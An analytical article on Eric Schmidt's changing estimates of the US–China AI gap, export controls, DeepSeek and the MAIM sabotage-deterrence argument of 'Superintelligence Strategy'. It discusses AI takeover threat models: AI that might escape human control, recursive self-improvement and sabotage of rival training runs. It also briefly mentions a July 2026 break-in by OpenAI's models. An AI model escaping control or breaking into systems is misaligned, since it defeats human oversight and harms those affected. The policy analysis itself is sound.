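# Eric Schmidt's changing view of the US–China AI race

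## Who Eric Schmidt is, and why he said the United States was years ahead

Eric Schmidt is an American computer scientist, investor and government adviser who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. Over the past decade he has spent much of his time and money on whether the United States can stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI), and few private citizens have had more influence on how US officials think about it. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two to three years. He withdrew that figure in November, and in 2026 he put the gap at about six months.

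People in Washington listened to him because he had held senior posts in both technology and defence. After running Google, he was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2018 and a technical adviser there until 2020. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise Pentagon leaders on technology. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up. When it closed, he founded a non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work, and about a dozen of the commission's staff joined him. In *The Bridge Builder*, a profile for The Wire China, Northrop (2022) counted 54 pieces of legislation that the commission had written and that had become law.

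A few terms recur in his arguments. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it; Schmidt usually calls these "open source". Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though Schmidt's use of the term varies.

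### "Two or three years"

In May 2024, on the sidelines of his own organisation's conference in Washington, Schmidt told Bloomberg's Caroline Hyde that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI, "which in my world is an eternity", and that he expected the lead to continue for a while. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* records his wording. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* also quotes him as saying, "We're the likely winner if we don't screw it up."

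Schmidt based most of his argument on chips, and called the shortage of them China's biggest obstacle. Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations across thousands of specialised processors, and each generation of models has needed far more computing than the last. A lab that cannot buy the best processors has to use more of a worse kind, wait longer, or train something smaller. If the shortage lasts through several generations, the lab falls further behind with each one.

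The shortage was partly deliberate. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the Biden administration tightened them sharply in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors and later the A800, a slowed-down version that Nvidia had made to fit under the first limit. In a 2026 discussion transcribed by CEOInterviews, Schmidt said he had strongly supported chip restrictions and had worked with both the Trump and Biden administrations to bring them in.

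He had not always believed in this kind of policy. In November 2017, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked him whether the United States should keep parts of the technology from other countries (*Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). Schmidt doubted that it would work. He said that too many people understood the mathematics, and that AI had no equivalent of fissile material, the scarce ingredient that lets governments restrict nuclear weapons. By March 2021 he was, in effect, treating advanced chips as that equivalent. He told the hosts of the Hoover Institution podcast *Pacific Century* (2021) that "software leaks", but that only two companies, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, made the most important chips, and that China had been trying to catch up with them for thirty years. His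 commission wanted the United States to stay two generations of chips ahead.

He expected the controls to widen the American lead. He put this most strongly in 2024 in a talk at Stanford, where he credited the United States with "a roughly ten-year chip advantage" in the most advanced class of chips. He told the students that America was a couple of years ahead in AI and guessed that it would get "a few more years ahead", according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*.

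The second reason was capital. Schmidt said at Stanford that the big AI companies had told him they needed $10 billion, $50 billion or $100 billion, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected to need about $300 billion. Very few countries could compete at those prices, but American firms could raise the money. Schmidt told CNBC that foreign investment and venture capital had dropped steeply in China while booming in the United States.

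Schmidt saw talent as another American advantage. His essay from two years earlier, *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (Schmidt, 2022), cited the Global AI Index, which ranked countries on 143 indicators. The United States beat China by its widest margin in talent, where it scored five times higher. Schmidt attributed the American leads in research and commercial AI to this advantage. He also thought Chinese developers had too little Chinese-language text to train on.

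This case is reasonable, but it has a weakness, judging by Schmidt's own numbers. In November 2023, Schmidt told senators in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security* that cheaper models, many of them open, trailed the frontier by about eighteen months to two years. Chinese engineers could download Meta's Llama 2 like anyone else, so a Chinese lab that built on it would start no more than about two years behind the best American systems. The "two or three years" can only have described China's ability to build a frontier model from scratch, and that kind of lead is less secure because a follower can reuse much of the leader's work. The chip argument also holds only if Chinese firms could not get enough processors by other routes and nobody found a much cheaper way to train a good model. Schmidt himself had said in October 2023 that training costs were falling very quickly.

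The figure was an impression, too, and he gave no way to measure it. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying, when he withdrew it, that a meeting had convinced him China was two to two and a half years behind. At Stanford he admitted that he changed his mind every six months on a related question, whether the gap between the top three models and everyone else's was growing or shrinking.

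### Why years mattered

Schmidt thought even a lead of two or three years was decisive because he expected AI to behave like search engines or social networks, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the rest and the early leader tends to keep the market. The size of the lead would then matter less than who held it when the market settled. In written testimony from February 2021, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022), he argued that if China got ahead, first-mover advantages would make it hard for the United States to catch up.

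Measuring the lead in years also gave the government a timescale for planning. Schmidt complained to his Hoover hosts that a Pentagon official with a new idea must plan two years ahead just to begin awarding the contract. A two-year lead in commercial laboratories therefore lasts about as long as one procurement cycle, and the military can lose the benefit entirely if it buys slowly.

Schmidt also used the lead to argue against regulation. In May 2024 he warned that premature rules could squander it, and said the companies' voluntary safety commitments were enough for the time being. A year earlier, when Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, he opposed it, saying it would benefit China, as Fortune (2023) reported. If China was a couple of years behind, as he said that October, the pause would have used up about a quarter of the lead. That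 could still be a reason to oppose it, given his belief that time matters more in this industry than in almost any other. But it is hard to reconcile calling the lead an eternity with saying the United States could not spare six months, and he never said how much of the lead he would trade for safety.

### The warnings that came before

Schmidt's confidence in 2024 was unusual for him, because he had warned Americans for most of the previous seven years that they were about to lose the AI race to China.

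Northrop dates Schmidt's change of view on China to somewhere between 2018 and 2021, but the CNAS transcript shows that he was already alarmed in November 2017. The Chinese government had just published an AI strategy, and he told the audience that it aimed to catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. "Trust me, these Chinese people are good," he said. Asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years, Schmidt said he assumed that the American lead would continue over that period and that China would catch up extremely quickly, so that in five years "we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States by then.

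Schmidt's five-year forecast ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. China had nothing comparable. Baidu, which Schmidt had named in 2017 as one of the three companies leading the field, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot the following March, and its market value fell by $3 billion as disappointed investors sold. Schmidt was right that the American lead would last five years, but wrong, or at least early, in predicting that China would then catch up. The October 2022 chip controls were only a month old, so they can explain very little of the lead, which came from American money, researchers and willingness to train very large models.

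In 2020 and 2021 Schmidt's warnings included calls for specific amounts of government funding. At an online event in August 2020 he said that without action Americans would ask in 10 or 20 years, "How could we have missed this?" He argued that the money for basic research had to come from government because philanthropy could not make up the difference. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reported this alongside the White House's plan at the time to raise spending on non-military AI research to $2 billion a year by 2022. Schmidt's commission wanted $32 billion a year.

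The commission delivered its final report of about 750 pages in March 2021. In the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told Congress that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they pointed out that most of the world's cutting-edge chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China. The chip advantage belonged largely to Taiwan. In his Senate testimony the week before, Schmidt had called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis" and warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI superpower within a decade. But he opposed a full decoupling of trade, which he said on the Hoover podcast "would be crazy".

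At the February 2021 hearing, Schmidt said the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post. Three years later, he put the lead at two or three years. By his estimate, the lead had grown even though Congress had not provided the $32 billion, which he was still requesting in November 2023. That fits his theory of the chip controls, but it fits less well with his claim that public research money would decide the contest, since the spending behind American labs' progress in those years was overwhelmingly private.

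Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who follows Chinese AI, had said much the same in 2022. He told Northrop that there was an incentive to "trump up" China's capabilities, that the American lead was enduring, and that China was not poised to overtake the United States. Over the next two years, events supported Ding's view, and Schmidt's own figures moved closer to it.

In October 2023 Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that China had come late to generative AI, was having trouble keeping up without the best chips, and was "a couple years behind". But Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) also quotes him predicting of the Chinese that "they're going to win". Seven months later he called the United States the likely winner. The Gazette prints only fragments of his remarks, so he may have attached a condition that the reporter left out. If he didn't, he reversed his forecast of who would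 win even though his estimate of the gap hardly changed.

### His investments

Schmidt has a large financial stake in the industry he advises on. When Northrop profiled him in 2022, he held about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock, chaired the AI company Sandbox AQ and sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, a military AI contractor. "I essentially invest in everything", he said at Stanford, explaining that he could not tell who would win. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission to get its records, objected to so much federal AI policy being in the hands of one person "who has a vested interest". A spokesperson replied that Schmidt volunteered his time and followed all conflict-of-interest rules, and another said that commissioners stepped out of discussions where they saw a conflict. Northrop found no evidence that the government had favored his companies.

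The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, raised a different complaint in April 2024, a month before the Bloomberg interview. It found in tax filings that in 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission, his private foundation had put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that passes money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. The group's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* also describes emails in which an employee of Schmidt's venture fund asked commission staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director at the commission agreed to help. Federal ethics rules bar officials like Schmidt from using staff time for personal purposes, so the request raises a question about his conduct, though the emails do not show whom the staff suggested.

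No reply from Schmidt himself about the Hillhouse money has surfaced. His venture fund did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project, and the Special Competitive Studies Project declined to comment. A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the feeder fund went into a portfolio of listed shares with no Chinese AI companies, and later that the portfolio had never held any "pure AI companies". The word "pure" matters because the Tech Transparency Project lists Alibaba and Baidu among the holdings, and both build AI as part of a larger business. An earlier report said that another Schmidt foundation owned shares in Alibaba and Tencent. Schmidt's spokesperson told Bloomberg that a third-party manager had picked them.

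Schmidt's Chinese investment makes him look inconsistent, but it does little to explain his views. It is worth about a third of one per cent of his Alphabet stock, and in those same years he pushed for chip restrictions that hurt Chinese AI firms. His American holdings are a more serious concern. In 2017 he worried about premature regulation. In December 2021, with China supposedly about to overtake, he wanted to wait "until something bad happens" before regulating. In May 2024, with China supposedly years behind, he again warned against regulating too early. His advice, which suits an investor in American AI, stayed the same even though his estimate of China's position changed. That is a good reason to examine closely whether either estimate supports leaving the companies alone.

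Schmidt's financial interests are a weaker reason to doubt the estimate itself. Someone seeking public money would do better to say that the country is losing, as Schmidt had in 2021, than to call its lead an eternity. And the estimate rested mainly on the claim that China could not get enough advanced chips, which anyone could check regardless of what Schmidt owned. By November 2024 he no longer believed that claim. He said the export controls had "worked for a while", but that Chinese firms seemed to have found the chips they needed (The Harvard Crimson, 2024).

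## How he came to think China had nearly caught up

Schmidt dropped the two-to-three-year estimate in November 2024, over several public appearances. On 18 November he told a forum at Harvard that the United States was slipping behind. The Harvard Crimson wrote of China's "newfound lead", though it does not quote him saying that China was ahead. Besides chips, Schmidt cited the Chinese government's heavy subsidies for AI companies and China's larger supply of electricity for the computers that train models.

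Six days later, Schmidt reminded CNN (2024) viewers that he had once told them America had a two-year advantage, and said, "It looks like it's over." China had released three models in a month that he thought were as powerful as the American ones. He pointed to China's money and talent but could not otherwise explain how it had done this under the chip restrictions. The host, Fareed Zakaria, who told viewers that he advised Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, did not ask which models Schmidt meant.

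He was more specific with Bloomberg. "I'm now wrong", he said, because in the previous couple of weeks China had released rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". One was Alibaba's Qwen. CEOInterviews transcribes the other as "Hongyong", which is probably Tencent's Hunyuan. The transcript has no date, but the interview is almost certainly from November 2024, because Schmidt was promoting *Genesis*, the book he also discussed on CNN, and Tencent released a large version of Hunyuan early that month.

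In mid-December he told ABC that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable", according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. This is hard to believe if China had been two years behind, because Chinese labs would have had to cover two and a half years of American progress in those six months. More likely, China was not that far behind in May 2024 and Schmidt noticed late.

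### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

Most people outside the industry noticed China's progress later still, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model of this kind, which had been previewed only four months earlier.

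DeepSeek also published its method. It started from its general-purpose model, V3, and had the model attempt many problems whose answers a computer program could check. Training then reinforced the correct attempts. Over many rounds, the model produced longer reasoning and corrected more of its own mistakes, with far fewer human-written examples than most researchers had thought necessary.

DeepSeek's low reported cost alarmed investors. Its technical report on V3 put the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 needed less computation partly because it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. But the $5.6 million left out salaries, earlier experiments, the price of the chips themselves and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek had shown that an experienced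 lab with a cluster of chips could do the final run cheaply, but nobody had shown that a newcomer could build such a model for $6 million.

R1 was also weaker evidence against the export controls than it seemed. The H800 chip complied with the October 2022 limits, and Washington did not ban its sale to China until a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore showed a gap in the first version of the rules, and the company still depended on Nvidia chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

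JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that R1 revealed how much of the underlying competition had gone unseen, but did not change it. That fits Schmidt's remarks of two months earlier. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argued that cheaper AI could even help the United States, since new products spread faster where start-ups and venture capital are plentiful.

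### From a "turning point" to six months

In a Washington Post op-ed on 28 January 2025, Schmidt called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point". According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race*, 2025), he wanted more American open-source work and more spending on infrastructure such as Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had just announced. He also urged the leading labs to share their training methods. He repeated the argument to the Financial Times in February, warning that most of the top American models were closed and that the West could lose to China unless it built open ones (Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*).

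In April he warned that China would win unless the United States acted, and he told Congress that the technology industry would need 90 to 100 more gigawatts of electricity by 2030. A typical nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. He recalled the estimate in a 2026 talk, which the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA covered in *Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року*. In the same talk he mentioned that he now had a data-centre business, so his advice to build more data centres also suits his investments.

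His fullest statement of 2025 was a New York Times essay in May with Selina Xu, a China researcher in his office. DT Next reprinted it as *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead*. Schmidt and Xu wrote that Chinese models were "very close behind U.S. versions", but a few paragraphs earlier they had made the stronger claim that China was "at parity or pulling ahead" in several technologies, "notably at the A.I. frontier". Their best evidence was DeepSeek's March update to V3, which was by some benchmarks the best model that did not use long reasoning, though by then the strongest models did use it.

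In the essay, he also worried that businesses around the world might end up building on Chinese technology, because Chinese companies give their models away while the leading American companies mostly charge for access. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he said that much of the world would use Chinese models for this reason. On the Moonshots podcast that November, he said that many governments and firms might choose them just to save money, according to TipRanks' *Ex-Google (GOOGL) CEO Eric Schmidt Warns Free Chinese AI Could Erode U.S*.

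He first put a number on the smaller gap in May 2026, at his own organisation's expo in Washington. He said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but current analysis put it within six months (CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026)). He described that gap as nanoseconds in his world, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026)). He liked having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open models, because nobody controls them once they are released. In his view, someone with bad intentions could add dangerous abilities to DeepSeek's model, whereas the authorities at least know whom to call about a closed American one.

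The programme he had recommended in the Washington Post the year before would add to the danger he described in 2026, because a terrorist can modify an American open-weight model just as easily as a Chinese one. He could answer that powerful open models will exist anyway, and that it is better for the world to build on American ones. That is a decent argument about influence, but it doesn't address misuse.

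He gave the six-month figure again in the talk that ZN.UA covered and on 22 October 2026 at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco. *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily (中国日报), also reports that he predicted most countries will use Chinese models and said China is not America's enemy. A Chinese state newspaper has reasons to like that message, but its six-month figure matches what he had said in May.

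| Date | Schmidt's estimate of the gap | Reason he gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Two-year lead "over"; China "very close" | New models, including Qwen |
| December 2024 | China had caught up in six months | Progress despite chip curbs |
| January 2025 | No figure; "a turning point" | DeepSeek's results with fewer resources |
| May 2025 | "Very close behind" | DeepSeek's March update to V3 |
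| May 2026 | Under six months | Near-frontier models on weaker Chinese chips |
| October 2026 | About six months | None reported |

### His recollection of 2025

The table does not fit Schmidt's May 2026 account that the gap shrank from one or two years to six months within a year. When the gap was supposedly one or two years, he was telling New York Times readers that Chinese models were very close behind. In June 2025, at the previous year's expo, he described an imaginary competitor about six months behind the United States, according to Fortune (2025). He was illustrating how a race could go wrong, not estimating the gap, but six months is an odd number to pick if he thought the real gap was one or two years.

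The October version is less precise. China Daily reports him saying that "one or two years ago" the gap was one to two years, and he may well still have thought so in October 2024. He had probably mixed up 2024 and 2025 by the following May. He could also have meant different things on different occasions, since a Chinese lab may match one American model on a set of tests but remain much further behind in everything else it would need to lead.

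When China narrowed the gap matters for judging the export controls. If China went from eighteen months behind to six between 2025 and 2026, then the controls stopped working during that year, or something else changed greatly. If China has been roughly six months behind since late 2024, the controls did not suddenly fail. They may have had little effect all along, or they may have helped keep the gap from closing.

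### How large the gap is

Measurements suggest the gap has been fairly steady. The research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (reported in Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). The lag is the time between an American model first reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Schmidt's estimate of six months is close to that average, and his earlier estimate of two to three years was probably much too long even when he gave it.

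Other informed guesses are close to the same number. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the lag at six months in January 2026, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had put it at three to six months in June 2025. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave Tuquero a wider range, six to eighteen months after each new best American model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more", and that America had a clear lead on tests that include long tasks done by AI agents.

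Each new American model is a chance to test these estimates. If six months is right, a Chinese lab should match the best new American model about half a year after its release, while Sheehan's range would allow a year and a half. The comparison would have to use fresh problems, because developers can train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks. It would still leave out any stronger models that American or Chinese labs have not released.

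The United States is much further ahead in compute. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Tuquero that there was "a really big difference" in the quality and quantity of chips the United States can make. American firms also have far more money to spend on them. JPMorganChase puts their AI spending at $490 billion in 2025, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in three years, according to Chan.

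Alibaba is only one company, and a count of all the AI chips in each country would be a better guide. Still, an advantage of this kind is hard to reconcile with a gap of nanoseconds. Chinese labs can stay within months of the frontier because they can reuse the leader's published methods. A lab short of chips can build one excellent model this way but still lack the capacity to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of copies of it to do research.

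China looks strongest in adoption abroad, but that measure also has the worst data. Bloomberg counted about 385 million downloads of Qwen by late 2025, according to TipRanks. Even American companies sometimes use Chinese models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used one to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. But one developer can download a model fifty times and never use it, and experts told Tuquero that figures on business use are generally unreliable. Schmidt's claim that most countries will choose Chinese models is a forecast, and testing it would require records of how much each model is used in each country and who pays for it.

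### Whether the export controls failed

Schmidt told the May 2026 expo that the chip controls he helped to bring in had seemed to work but had recently become less effective. He said Chinese engineers were getting close to the best American models on Huawei's slower Ascend chips, using clever software to compensate. He had just seen DeepSeek's V4, released the week before. According to JPMorganChase, V4 was reportedly trained on Huawei chips and is behind the frontier but better than any American open model.

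This is more careful than his 2024 claim, reported by The Harvard Crimson, that Chinese firms had matched American hardware. They had not, as he concedes when he describes the Ascend. Whether the controls failed depends on what they were for. If they were meant to keep China from building models near the frontier, they had failed by early 2025 at the latest. Judging whether they slowed China down requires estimating how good Chinese models would be if the labs could buy every chip they wanted.

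There is good reason to think they would be better. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of the controls and because they have less capital. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's turn to cheap open-weight models to constraints that are "due in large part to US export controls". If Rhodium is right, the export controls Schmidt championed helped produce the many free Chinese models he now complains about.

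The export controls have also changed while Schmidt has been judging them. In July 2025 the Commerce Department let Nvidia resume selling China a less advanced chip. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, with a 25 per cent tariff and a cap of half the number Nvidia sells to American customers. Smugglers have brought in better chips. When a Chinese lab trains on smuggled or newly licensed Nvidia chips, the fault lies with enforcement or with the decision to loosen the rules. Only models trained on Chinese chips support Schmidt's point that clever engineers can work around the controls.

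Training a model is harder for chips than answering users' questions, because thousands of them must work in step for weeks and one slow connection can hold up the rest. A full account of which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, and how many, would be better evidence about the export controls than another benchmark score.

The H200 sales may provide a rough test of how much the export controls matter. If Chinese labs buy large numbers of the chips and the lag then shrinks, a lack of chips was holding them back. If the lag stays at six or seven months despite the purchases, the controls matter less than their defenders think.

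Chinese labs may also be benefiting from distillation, which chip controls cannot prevent. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, so it gets some of the benefit of the other company's training without paying for the computing behind it. In early 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

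Outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress this explains. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

American labs have an interest in exaggerating how much Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, and the developers have an interest in playing it down. Distillation cannot explain all of China's progress, since DeepSeek published efficiency methods that other labs have studied and used. But if it explains most of that progress, Chinese labs can stay about six months behind American ones but will struggle to pass them, and the most useful restriction would be on access to models, not chips. American companies could test this by closing the suspect accounts and seeing whether the lag grows over the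 next few Chinese releases.

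## Why he says a race to AGI is dangerous

Schmidt believes that a lead of a few months in AI could decide which country dominates the world, and that a country trying to turn such a lead into permanent control would provoke an attack.

At the Harvard forum on 18 November 2024, Schmidt said the first country to build AGI would have "AI scientists" that work far faster than human ones, and so "a very, very profound advantage". The Harvard Crimson also quotes him as saying, "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified."

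If that is right, the United States has an obvious reason to hurry. The next day the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. But Schmidt opposed the idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that such a project would make the United States less safe. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI labs.

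### How a few months could lead to an attack

The argument has five steps:

1. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next and progress speeds up. This is recursive self-improvement.
2. A country that reaches this stage a few months early can pull so far ahead that nobody catches it.
3. It then gets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and with it the power to dominate everyone else.
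4. A rival that believes this cannot accept second place.
5. The rival will steal, sabotage or bomb while it still can.

Schmidt doesn't give enough support for the claim that nobody could catch up. Suppose that automated research runs ten times as fast as human research, and that the leader starts six months before the follower. By the time the follower starts, the leader has made as much progress as human researchers would make in five years. But if the follower speeds up just as much, it reaches every milestone six months after the leader, and the difference in ability shrinks once progress slows. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to hold the follower back, or has something the follower can't get, such as enough chips.

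Schmidt's own explanation, in an April 2025 TED talk, was that AI companies are "network-effect businesses" in which the rate of improvement decides everything. He imagined a lab with 1,000 programmers creating a million artificial ones. His example describes a feedback loop inside the lab more than a network effect, and the loop's strength depends partly on how many chips the lab has to run the artificial programmers.

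In the same talk, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt acted out the rest of the argument with his interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu. He asked Sidhu to imagine being the good guy, six months ahead on the way to superintelligence, with Schmidt as the bad guy. The bad guy knows that he will never catch up and that Sidhu will soon be able to destroy him. He tries to steal the code, but Sidhu's security is too good, and the spies he sends also fail. Next he tries to tamper with Sidhu's model to put himself a day ahead. When that fails, he has one choice left: "Bomb your data center."

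Schmidt didn't name the countries, but he had just been talking about the United States and China, and he then called them the only two willing to spend enough. He said nuclear opponents were already having conversations like this, and that the danger was probably five years away.

In this example, good security makes war more likely, because each successful defence pushes the bad guy towards something more violent. The example also assumes the bad guy is sure Sidhu will succeed. A real government would be guessing about a technology whose timing Schmidt came to doubt. It would have to weigh a possible defeat some years away against near-certain, immediate retaliation from a nuclear-armed country. Most governments would probably stop at spying and tampering.

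### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues object to an AGI Manhattan Project mainly because China would notice it and respond. Its data centres would be too big to hide from satellites, and its purpose would be to gain a decisive advantage over China. The plan works only if China accepts permanent inferiority, or does nothing while the United States rushes to build a system that might escape human control and harm everyone.

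They expect China to sabotage the project instead, and the United States to do the same to a Chinese one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A state has little reason to try for sole control of superintelligence if it knows its rivals will sabotage any attempt.

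The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already exists and needs no treaty as long as governments understand their position. To keep it stable, they want governments to build data centres away from cities, find ways to check on each other's projects and make clear how they would escalate.

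MAIM is meant to stop a monopoly while letting competition continue. It is the deterrence part of the paper's three-part strategy. The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building safeguards into them. Under the third, competitiveness, the United States would make more of its own chips, so that it depends less on Taiwan, and bring AI into its armed forces.

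These aims conflict over export controls. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage, but the controls that Schmidt championed are meant to give China one. He told the TED audience that Henry Kissinger had asked him and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, to hold unofficial talks with the Chinese, who raised the chip restrictions more than any other issue. Withholding chips is less alarming than a crash programme to build superintelligence, but if the argument for MAIM is right, withholding them gives China some of the same reasons for sabotage.

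### Would the threat of sabotage work?

States can deter each other this way only if they can tell how close their rivals are. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often can't, because spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method. *Superintelligence Strategy*, however, argues that AI labs are easy to spy on because they employ many people, use ordinary office software and need enormous buildings.

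That is probably true of the labs' general direction, but less so of a breakthrough that takes a few months. Schmidt's record supports Arnold. Despite his contacts, he was surprised by the Chinese models of November 2024, even though their developers had released them to the public. An intelligence agency should do better, but it would have the harder task of finding a secret project.

It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that MAIM could be as stable as nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI systems that improve themselves with little human involvement as the most dangerous development. But labs hand over their research to AI gradually, so there is no obvious point at which a government must act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose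 that governments discuss beforehand what they would not tolerate. This would help, though a government that announces a precise limit also tells its rival how far it can safely go.

Sabotage might not stop a determined country. A developer can spread training over several sites, keep copies of its models and put some of its computers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the largest projects need too much power and equipment to hide, and that protecting them would take years. Their argument is stronger for now. But an attack on a data centre destroys only equipment, and the researchers still know how to build the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. If a few months are decisive, such a delay is valuable, but the attacker would have to keep causing new ones.

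The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, so a country that does nothing is safe. MAIM instead requires a country to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate, at a building where people are training AI. The estimate may be wrong, and the other side may regard the strike as an act of war.

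Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing what states would do anyway, not urging anyone to attack. They want clear rules of escalation so that a small act of sabotage doesn't grow into a war. This is a fair defence of their intentions, but the threats may not deter a rival. A threat of hacking is credible, but hacking may only slow a project down. Bombing would do far more damage, but a nuclear power may not believe that its rival would dare. MAIM therefore seems more likely to produce constant low-level sabotage than the stable standoff it is meant to create.

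The strategy also suits the AI industry. A Manhattan Project could have put the leading labs under government direction. Schmidt and his co-authors would keep the labs private and have the government supply security, chips and military contracts. Schmidt invests widely in AI, and Wang's company sold to both the labs and the Pentagon. Three months after the paper came out, Wang joined Meta to lead its new superintelligence lab.

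In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls it "a self-serving con" to say that slowing down AI would hand victory to China. He was writing about technology executives and politicians, and his charge only partly fits *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper rejects both a hands-off approach and a state monopoly, and its plan to track every advanced chip would burden the industry. But it also rejects a moratorium, and at TED Schmidt dismissed a call by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to halt work on AI agents. Schmidt said that stopping things "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work" and that the answer was guardrails.

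### Does a narrow gap make the race safer?

If China is only about six months behind, as Schmidt now says, it has less reason to attack. A country that close can hope to win, or at least to get superintelligence soon after its rival, whereas one that is three years behind and falling further back may feel it has nothing to lose. But Schmidt's example at TED also involved a six-month gap. If he is right that a lead of months is decisive, either country could take that lead with very little warning while the two are nearly level.

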